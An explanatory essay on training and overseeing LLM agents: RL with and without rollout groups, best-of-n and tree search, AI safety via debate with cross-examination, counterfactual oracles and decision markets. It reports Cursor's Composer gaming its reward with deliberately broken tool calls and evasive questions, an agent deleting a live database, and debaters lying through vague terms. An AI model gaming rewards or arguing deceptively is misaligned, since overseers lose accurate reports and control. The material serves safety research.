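The method depends on the same prompt x appearing in both terms. In the theory behind DPO, the reward of an answer also includes a quantity that depends only on the prompt and is impractical to compute. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes this quantity only if the answers share a prompt.

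GRPO and DPO both judge an answer as a whole. A long solution to a math problem may contain one good idea and twenty routine lines, but GRPO gives every line the same advantage. An older algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), scores the parts separately. It trains a second network, called a *value network* or *critic*, to predict from any point in the answer how much reward will follow. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) checked these predictions on math problems and found that the network ranked alternative steps barely better than chance.

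VinePPO replaces the prediction with a direct measurement. The trainer stops at a midpoint s, feeds the partial solution back to the model, and has it finish the solution K times. The estimated value of s is the average reward of these continuations:

V(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.

A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 7 of 8 succeed after it, its advantage is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. Most steps had an advantage near zero because they barely changed the chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues used the continuations only to estimate values and trained the model on the original solution. On two sets of math problems, their method beat PPO and GRPO, and it reached the other methods' best scores up to three times faster.

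The name comes from the "vine" variant of another algorithm, TRPO, which needs a local simulator, meaning an environment that lets the learner return to intermediate states. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, few environments outside language allow this, and Gym, a standard toolkit, only resets to the start. Sampling eight continuations from every step of a 30-step agent task would require 240 partial rollouts, each in its own copy of the environment as it stood at that step.

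### When each situation occurs only once

An agent that learns from live use can't collect a group of attempts from the same starting point. A programmer asks for a particular change to a particular codebase, reacts to what the agent does, and moves on. A GRPO group would contain only that one attempt, so developers need another way to judge whether the result was good.

In principle, a model can learn from a single attempt. Training methods of this type push the model towards or away from an attempt in proportion to R − b, where R is the reward and b is a *baseline*, roughly the expected reward in that situation. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the attempt, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and mainly reduces noise. Without a baseline, attempts that earn 9 and 10 both get a strong push upwards, and the model needs many more attempts to learn the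 difference. GRPO estimates the baseline by making more attempts from the same start, but a baseline can also be estimated from past experience.

Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt. If the estimate is 0.6 and the model succeeds, the advantage is 0.4, and the estimate then moves up a little. Older results count for less as the model changes. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with their method and with GRPO, then compared the results on five math competitions, drawing 32 answers to each problem. When only the most common answer to each problem was scored, their method got 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The average accuracy of single answers was almost identical, at 56.0% and 55.7%.

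This "single-stream" training uses no groups but still relies on repetition. Each running estimate applies to one prompt, so it is useful only if that prompt comes up again. Xu and Ding also drew eight answers to every prompt before training began. When they removed the estimate, performance fell sharply. Their method therefore suits a fixed set of training problems better than a stream of customer requests.

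In *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts the value of its current position before each action, using two reserved entries in its vocabulary. This prediction serves as the baseline, so training needs neither a group of rollouts nor a separate critic. Agents were trained on simulated household tasks and a simulated web shop, with one rollout per task. They succeeded about as often as with PPO and more often than with GRPO, and SAPO used 24.8% less peak memory than PPO. The prediction can work for a situation that occurs only once, provided it resembles earlier ones. However, the critics tested in *VinePPO* were poor at predicting value, which is a reason for caution, although those tests used math problems rather than agent tasks. Both of SAPO's environments also reset after each episode, so an agent's mistakes did not affect the next task.

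*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor used real users' reactions to train a model that suggests code while a programmer types. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should make it only when p exceeds 25%. The trainer doesn't need a second attempt at the same moment, because the reward for showing nothing is known in advance. With over 400 million requests a day, the noise in single reactions averages out. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

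A rejected suggestion takes a moment of a programmer's attention. The company has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect users' reactions, update the weights, run a set of tests, and can release a new version about every five hours. Compared with the earlier version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and the team says the signal is noisy and requires large batches.

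The agent also learned to exploit the reward. At first the team discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team caught both problems and changed the reward. Users currently react within an hour of an edit, so a reward based on those reactions would probably miss damage discovered a week later. The team also learns about a bad action from a user who has already experienced it, so correcting the model doesn't help that user.

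Conversation logs are a compromise, because they preserve the model's side of the situation after the user has left. Jin and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about a quarter of the messages, users tried again with some feedback on the first answer. The researchers had a model revise the unsatisfactory answer using that feedback, and paired the revision with the original. Where there was no feedback, they paired the best and worst of 64 new answers. A model trained on these best-and-worst pairs won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions.

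However, no user saw the 64 new answers. The researchers could resample the model but not the person, so a reward model scored each answer against a summary of the user's past preferences. Their reasoning experiment, which raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, relied even more on simulation, with simulated users pointing out which step of a solution was wrong.

Live experience can also be used only to choose between trained models. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers a developer with too few live episodes for further training. The developer trains several models on old data, then uses a *bandit algorithm* to choose which one answers each new request. The algorithm gradually favours the model whose output users edit least. It compares averages over many different requests, so no request has to occur twice.

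### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use several attempts without training anything. In *best-of-n*, the model writes n answers, a scorer ranks them, and the user receives only the top one.

Selection makes the answers differ from what the model would normally give, and there is a formula for how much. Let v be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, every v from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of n has density n·v^(n−1), which bunches up near 1. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

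∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At n = 64 it is about 3.17 nats, so eight times as many drafts add less than 2 nats. Developers monitor this figure because a scorer is more likely to misjudge answers that are unusual for the model.

The formula is exact only if every possible answer has a negligible probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that otherwise the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing among several drafts cannot change its output, so the true divergence is zero.

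None of this depends on whether the n attempts were drafts or completed rollouts, but the consequences for the world differ greatly. Suppose each rollout has a 2% chance of causing irreversible harm, independently of the others. The chance that eight rollouts cause at least one such harm is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9%.

A good scorer will probably reject the rollout that deleted the database, but only after the database has been deleted. If the eight attempts are only drafts and the agent carries out just the winner, the risk stays at about 2% when the scores are unrelated to danger, and falls when dangerous plans score lower. Even a scorer that always picked the most dangerous draft could not raise the risk above 14.9%.

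Ranking drafts is limited too, because an agent can't write out a whole rollout without knowing how its tools will respond. In practice, it drafts several versions of the next action, a judge picks one, the agent carries it out, and the process repeats. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) object in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that this ties the agent to its current plan. If a task has an easy route and a hard one, an agent that has started on the hard one will keep choosing the best next step along it.

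### Choosing among completed runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore rank whole rollouts. Their agent, Agent S3, operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing, and sometimes running code. It attempts a task up to ten times. A model writes a short account of what every action changed in each attempt, and a judge model compares the accounts and picks the best attempt.

They tested this on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, allowing 100 steps per attempt:

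| Method | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S3, one rollout | GPT-5 | 62.6% |
| Agent S3, best of ten | GPT-5 | 69.9% |
| Agent S3, best of ten | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, five each | 72.6% |
| GTA1, ranking each action before it runs | GPT-5 | 63.4% |

People scored 72.36% on the same benchmark. Much of the difference in the table between ranking completed rollouts and ranking drafts may come from the underlying agents, since GTA1 is a different agent from Agent S3. With another model, o3, GTA1 scored 53.1% even with its ranking, while Agent S3 scored 61.1% on a single rollout.

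The results depended heavily on how the judge evaluated the rollouts. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single rollout succeeded 49.8% of the time. A judge that rated ten rollouts one by one raised this only to 50.4%, while the judge that compared them directly raised it to 60.2%. On the 159 tasks where GPT-5's ten rollouts included both successes and failures, the comparing judge picked a success 78.4% of the time, according to the benchmark's scoring scripts.

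Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues state that these scores assume the agent can produce several independent rollouts from the same initial state. Virtual machines usually make this possible, but on a user's live desktop, parallel attempts would interfere with each other. Separate machines aren't always enough, because attempts may share an email account, a cloud drive or a shopping cart. Following common practice, the researchers left out eight OSWorld tasks that needed Google Drive credentials, which the sandbox lacked.

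After the judge picks a winning attempt, its result still has to take effect in the real world. For a spreadsheet, the user can just keep the file from the winning machine. For a flight booking, the ten copies either made ten real bookings or used a simulated airline site. In the second case, the agent has to repeat the winning steps on the real site, where the price may have changed and the last seat may be gone.

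### Searching by acting

Ranking completed rollouts wastes effort if they all go wrong at the same early step. *Tree search* returns to a promising earlier point and tries a different action from there, as chess programs do. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, McAleer and colleagues applied it to agents that use websites, and every trial action took effect on the site itself.

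At each step, the model proposes up to five actions, and the agent carries out each one and adds the resulting page to a list. The agent then returns to the most promising page on the list. Another model estimates from screenshots how close that page is to the goal. The search continues until a page appears to meet the goal or the agent has examined 20 pages. The agent then goes to the best page it has found. With these settings, it could try nearly a hundred actions before committing to one path.

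Search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of real websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena. These scores are low by later standards, and a better-designed agent at the time reached 45.7% on WebArena without search. The comparison with whole-rollout ranking is more informative, because both methods used the same agent and scoring model. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time on its own. Ranking whole rollouts levelled off at about 30%, and search reached 37.0%.

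To return the agent to an earlier page, Koh and colleagues reset the whole website and replayed the actions that had led to that page. They didn't use the browser's back button because it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Replaying works if the same actions always lead to the same page, which was true of their copied websites. On a real shop's website, an item may have sold out before the replay, and nobody can reset the shop.

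They acknowledge that a deployed agent would have to exclude irreversible actions, which they call "destructive", such as placing an order. They suggest using a classifier to recognize these actions in advance, fixed rules about which pages are off limits, or a world model that predicts an action's result without carrying it out. They left these proposals for later work and did not test them.

Koh and colleagues also see an advantage over whole-rollout ranking, because a search can build the restriction into the function that scores pages. In the search they ran, however, that function scored a page only after the agent had reached it, so the agent would already have placed an order before the function could score the result. A safeguard would have to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. That check is a form of draft ranking, and it loses the benefit of scoring an action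 by what it does.

They expected search to be easier in settings such as programming, where an agent can always undo its actions or start again. That holds for code in a container, but the PocketOS agent deleted the live database while doing a programming task.

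## Debate and the questioning of earlier copies

Checking an agent's actions before they take effect helps only if the person checking can tell good actions from bad ones. *Debate* is meant to help a judge who knows less than the model. Two models argue over an answer or a proposed action, and the judge decides which made the better case. Some versions also let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which is easy to arrange with a language model but impossible with a person.

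### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters can be copies of the same model.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, even though the judge has heard nothing about beaches, prices or the weather in February.

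The complete case for Bali would be a tree containing every reason, every objection and every reply. The debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks its best available reply at every turn, so the loser probably had no better path. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in the board game Go can still learn something about the opening moves from the final score of a game between experts.

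Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. Results so far vary with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, while its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues also showed that lying is easier when the liar doesn't have to commit to a specific answer. Their judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. In a debate in words, a liar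 can get the same freedom by using a vague term.

### Asking a debater what it meant

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019 and describe it in *Writeup*. They had people debate physics puzzles in front of non-expert judges. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

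"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone displaces more water as it sinks, but the water level doesn't rise, because the air was already displacing that water. The level would rise if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't.

If the honest debater objects, "The displacement doesn't increase," the dishonest debater can reply, "I meant the ice alone, and it sits deeper now." If the honest debater instead objects, "That wouldn't make the tub overflow," the dishonest debater can reply, "I meant the whole iceberg, including the air." Either reply sounds reasonable, and the judge will hear only one of them.

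*Cross-examination* removes this choice. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent from just after it made the argument, "Do you mean the ice and the air, or only the ice?" The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice," the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "both," the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.

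The copy might also answer differently each time, so the rules let the questioner ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy gives each of the two meanings half the time, ten tries will produce both with probability 1 − 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 99.8%. If it gives one meaning only a tenth of the time, the probability falls to about 65%.

Barnes and colleagues worried that training models this way might never settle. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own.

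### From PSPACE to NEXP

To estimate what debate could achieve, theorists replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and assume perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues showed that such a debate can answer any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

One such problem is simulating a small system for a trillion steps. Alice states the final result and the state at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half. After about 40 rounds, they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step, and the judge checks it.

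This procedure fails if the system's state is too large to write out. Alice can then only summarize the midpoint, and can later reinterpret the summary to suit whichever half Bob attacks. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for individual details, such as the seven-thousandth digit of the midpoint state. The copy's answers can't depend on where the dispute went later. Together, the answers work like a document that Alice has committed to but nobody has to write. Bob looks for an error in it, and the judge reads only the few digits involved in the disputed step.

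Cross-examination therefore extends debate to *NEXP*, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check step by step, even if the proof is exponentially long. For a question of 100 characters, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps. NEXP includes all of PSPACE. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain that this raised the hope that debate might support any correct answer that has some argument, however large, whose individual steps a human can understand. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify.

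### When the debaters are people

Barnes and colleagues note that nobody can copy a human debater as they were ten minutes ago, so they designed games to give people incentives similar to those that copying would create. In *good-faith backtracking*, a debater who gets a surprising answer to a question about an earlier claim can take the debate back to that round. The opponent confirms the answer, and the two replay the debate from there. If a debate finishes without any backtracking, each side could evidently predict the other's answers, which is almost as good as having them in writing. But the opponent still remembers what happened after the claim, so the game depends on good faith.

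The other game uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins, because Bob's answer was recognizably shaped by later events. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. It replaces Bob's earlier self with a different person, who might honestly understand Bob's words differently.

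### What the copy has to contain

Copying is simple with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, suggest either running several copies or querying one model with the earlier messages removed from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same step as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds tools that would let debaters inspect their opponent's inner workings as they were at any earlier point.

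Cross-examination requires a copy of the debater with its full agent state from the moment of the claim. The copy must have no information about the later debate, and its answers must have no effect except as text for the judge to read. A developer can meet all these conditions with saved files.

Cross-examination restores an earlier state of the agent and resamples from it, without rewinding the world. The disputed facts only have to stay the same during the debate, since otherwise the questioner might mistake a change in the facts for a change in the debater's story. Restoring the agent alone is clearly enough for debaters that only write, but it is less clear whether it is enough for agents that keep memories and use tools.

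### A debate over a database migration

Suppose an agent maintains a car-rental firm's booking system. It proposes to merge two customer tables at 11 p.m. and delete the originals, which nobody could then fully reconstruct. Alice argues for the proposal and Bob argues against it. The judge is a manager who can't read database code.

Alice says, "The backup will survive a failed migration, and restoring it takes ten minutes." The firm has two backups. A snapshot on the same volume takes ten minutes to restore, but a failed migration could destroy it. An off-site backup would survive, but restoring it takes six hours. Bob asks a copy of Alice from just after she made the argument which backup it means. If the copy names the snapshot, Bob disputes that the snapshot would survive, and if it names the off-site backup, Bob disputes the ten minutes. The manager can settle either point by checking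 the hosting provider's settings.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a debate over a large set of code changes narrows to the question of which version of a library the live system uses. In both cases the judge consults an existing record, and nobody has to run anything.

**Debaters with lasting memory.** Suppose Alice keeps notes in a file and updates them after each exchange. When Bob attacks the restore time, Alice writes, "Say we meant the snapshot." If the developer truncates the context but doesn't restore the file, the earlier copy of Alice will read the note and give the convenient answer. The developer therefore has to save the memory file each time a debater makes a claim. The weights can also change if the developer updates the model during a long debate.

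Irving and colleagues considered debaters that remember earlier debates. They argued that this doesn't change the best strategy, because each debate is a separate game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That argument doesn't apply to notes that a debater writes during a debate and that its earlier copy then reads.

Suppose the manager approves the migration, the agent runs it, and bookings start to fail. An investigator can still restore Alice as of 10 p.m. and ask, "Do any customers have software that reads the old tables directly?" The answer may reveal something that Alice kept from the manager. But if the copy still has a live connection to the database, it can see the merged tables and work out what has happened, so the investigator has to disconnect it or connect it to a saved copy of the old database. The second option means that cross-examination needs a snapshot of part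 of the world. The copy's answer also doesn't restore the old tables. Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, because an agent can't work out its next action until it has taken the previous one. The next debate would therefore start from the merged database.

Only an experiment can settle some claims. Before the migration, Bob might have argued that some customers run their own software on the old tables and that the migration would break it. The firm has no list of such software, and rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database wouldn't test it, because the copy wouldn't include the customers' computers. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Barnes and colleagues had similar trouble with a puzzle about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos showed what a slinky does,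 but none of the debaters could explain why, so the researchers decided to avoid such questions.

A good outcome here might be for Alice to admit that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such an admission if the debater can defend it. The manager would then have to decide from a forecast about an action nobody has taken.

### When the judge has to sample the world

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol allows for claims that involve chance. One debater, Alice, states the probability of each step in an argument. To decide how an uncertain step turns out, each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. The result is random as long as at least one copy draws its number fairly, so Alice can't arrange a series of lucky events that are each plausible but would almost never happen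 together.

If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge estimates it by sampling repeatedly from an *oracle*, a source of answers that the debaters don't control. In one example, Alice says there is a ¾ chance that a human would find a serious flaw in a certain study. The judge puts the question to many raters and checks whether about three-quarters of them agree. The number of samples is

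r = 192 · d² · log 100,

where d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly the final answer depends on the oracle's probabilities. With K = 1, this comes to about 20 million samples. The constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

The samples must also be independent answers to the same query. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. It is reasonable for human opinion, since many raters can read the same study. However, the oracle in both papers can also represent sensor readings or the responses of outside software. If the disputed step is whether the migration will break customers' software, the judge would have to run the migration many times on the same customers, restoring their systems each time. For this kind of claim, the protocol requires resetting the world,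 even though the debaters only need copies.

### Protocols that need fewer copies

Even with perfect copying, debate is open to what Barnes and Christiano call an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he can't say which range contains a factor without finding one, which may be practically impossible. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

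*Prover-estimator debate*, introduced in 2025, is meant to solve this problem. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's error is only 0.1. After another such round it is only 0.01, so Alice gets very little reward for obfuscation.

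In return, an honest argument has to be *stable*, which means small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ in their 2026 version, which corrects a mistake in the original main theorem. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion must be at most ρε. They calculate that ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do.

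For a claim that a migration is safe because ten conditions all hold, ρ is 10, since a 1% chance of error in each condition can add up to 10%. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the migration. If the only available argument is less stable than the protocol allows, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Before an irreversible action, rejecting a correct argument is better than accepting a wrong one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case instead of on average.

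Prover-estimator debate requires the developer to be able to restore the debater, Alice, to her starting state, but it doesn't need a saved copy of her for every claim. At the end of the debate, the protocol queries Alice "with no other debate context" to get the evidence that the human judge will check. The proof relies on this step because answers that can't depend on the course of the debate must all come from one consistent body of evidence.

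In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use no copies. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the location takes 20 bits, and the result and inputs take 3 in total. They call this cross-examination as well, but the written record replaces the copy because Alice can't revise it once Bob has attacked.

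They prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class that allows some fixed advice for each input length. But Alice has to write out the whole computation, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. NEXP allows exponentially long arguments, which are far too long to write down, so debates that rely on them still need the copies.

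In the migration debate, Alice would have to list every assumption, including which backup it meant and how long a restore would take, before Bob said anything. Bob would then point to one entry, and nobody would need to question an earlier copy of Alice. But if Bob pointed to the entry "no customer's software reads the old tables," the manager would still have no way to check it before 11 p.m.

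## Questions about actions that were not taken

Whether the manager approves or refuses the 11 p.m. migration, nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice. Let Y(1) be the number of bookings that fail the next day with the migration, and Y(0) the number that fail without it. The effect of the migration on this firm on this night is Y(1) − Y(0), but the firm's records will contain only one of these numbers. Statisticians call this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

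A reset would remove most of the problem. The manager could run the day with the migration, restore the databases and the customers' computers and memories, and then run the day again without it. Apart from the migration and its effects, only chance events would differ between the two runs.

The usual substitute is a randomized experiment, which repeats the action across similar cases. Suppose a hosting company serves 200 rental firms and randomly picks 100 to migrate. If those firms average 7 failed bookings and the others average 3, the estimated average effect is 4 more failed bookings per firm. This could mean that every firm lost four bookings, or that one firm in ten lost forty because it ran its own software on the old tables. The estimate also assumes that one firm's migration doesn't affect another firm's bookings. And the company has to carry out 100 migrations to get the estimate,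 so the experiment doesn't help if the question is whether anyone should migrate at all.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to ask a model. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would gain from giving self-fulfilling answers.

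Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle for a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With some small probability, a random device triggers an *erasure*. Nobody sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
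3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I · S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula such as −(F − o)² that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the value it actually expects. Since the answer affects the reward only when it is erased unread, the oracle's best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't gain by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

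Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those people read, because the readers changed the profits. An oracle scored on the predictions people read could have been perfectly accurate by predicting 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

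The method never needs to rewind the world, because the random device sometimes makes the "counterfactual" happen. But erasures have to recur on questions similar enough that the oracle can apply what it learns from one to the next. With an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. The event in question also still has to happen after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and would then base its answer on a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

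These conditions are hard to accept if the answer might be a warning. With a 1% erasure rate, one warning in a hundred never arrives, and the oracle learns from the disaster that follows. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so real users always get their answer. The answer's accuracy then depends on how well that model predicts what would follow an erasure, which never happens in reality.

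### Why honest forecasts require trying every action

A counterfactual oracle predicts only what happens if nobody reads its answer, but a manager choosing between several actions needs a forecast for each. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* for this purpose. Experts forecast the result of every available action, the decision maker takes the one that looks best, and the experts are paid for their forecasts about that action. Forecasts about the other actions are void.

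*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit from lying in such a market. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a ⅔ chance of making a profit and wind a ⅖ chance. One expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only ⅓. The company uses a proper scoring rule to pay experts for improving on the current forecast. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

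The company can check only the forecast for the action it takes, a problem the same group had described in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The 2014 paper proves that a decision market can make honesty the single best strategy only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. Suppose the company would never choose wind after some set of forecasts. Two experts who disagree only about wind would then expect the same payment for any given report, so the payments can't give both a reason to report what they believe.

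Any positive probability is enough if the company adjusts the payments. Let φ(a) be the probability that the company takes action a. The company divides the usual score for a by φ(a), so a rarely tested forecast counts for more when it is tested. The expected payment is φ(a) × score/φ(a), which equals the score, as if the company had tested every action. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will study every topic if any question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded carry proportionally more weight.

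Small probabilities can produce noisy estimates and large losses. Suppose a decision maker takes a certain action with probability 0.001 at each of 10,000 decisions. It will take the action about 10 times, and each observation will have a weight of 1,000, the inverse of the probability. That count typically varies by about three in either direction, so the weighted total can easily be off by a third. The same weight turns a forecaster's one-point loss into a loss of 1,000 points. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists highly variable payments and large worst-case losses for the decision maker among the drawbacks of small probabilities.

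Ten poor investments in 10,000 decisions might be acceptable in exchange for good advice, but ten deletions of a live database would not be. After the first deletion, later decisions would no longer start from the same situation. Lowering the probability of deletion to one in a million still leaves about a 1% chance of a deletion over 10,000 decisions, and in the other 99% of cases nobody ever checks the forecast about deletion. A lower probability makes both the harm and the feedback less likely, so no probability makes the action both safe and informative.

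The threat to take a bad action must also be believable. Chen and colleagues concede that it may not be, since the decision maker must risk taking an action after learning that it is undesirable. If a forecaster doubts that anyone would carry out a catastrophic action, the large weight on that forecast provides no incentive. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids deliberate randomization in a setting where several people report at once without seeing each other's reports. Each is unsure what the others will say, so every decision still seems possible. That uncertainty would disappear for an action that everyone knows is catastrophic.

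### Asking for a recommendation

A decision maker who can't risk trying every action can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its result. The decision maker always follows the recommendation.

Paying the expert for an accurate forecast would encourage a bad recommendation here. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to one bad outcome. With a standard scoring rule, an honest forecast earns ¼ on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert would recommend the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict.

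Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme avoids this problem only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected value m, the outcome turns out to be worth y, and the payment is

m · y − m²/2.

The expert in effect buys m shares that each pay y, at a price that starts at zero and rises with every share. An expert who expects an action to be worth μ maximizes the expected payment by reporting m = μ, which gives μ²/2. This is 0.32 for an action worth 0.8 on average and 0.125 for one worth 0.5. The expert therefore recommends the better action and reports its true expected value, without anyone having to take a bad action to keep the expert honest.

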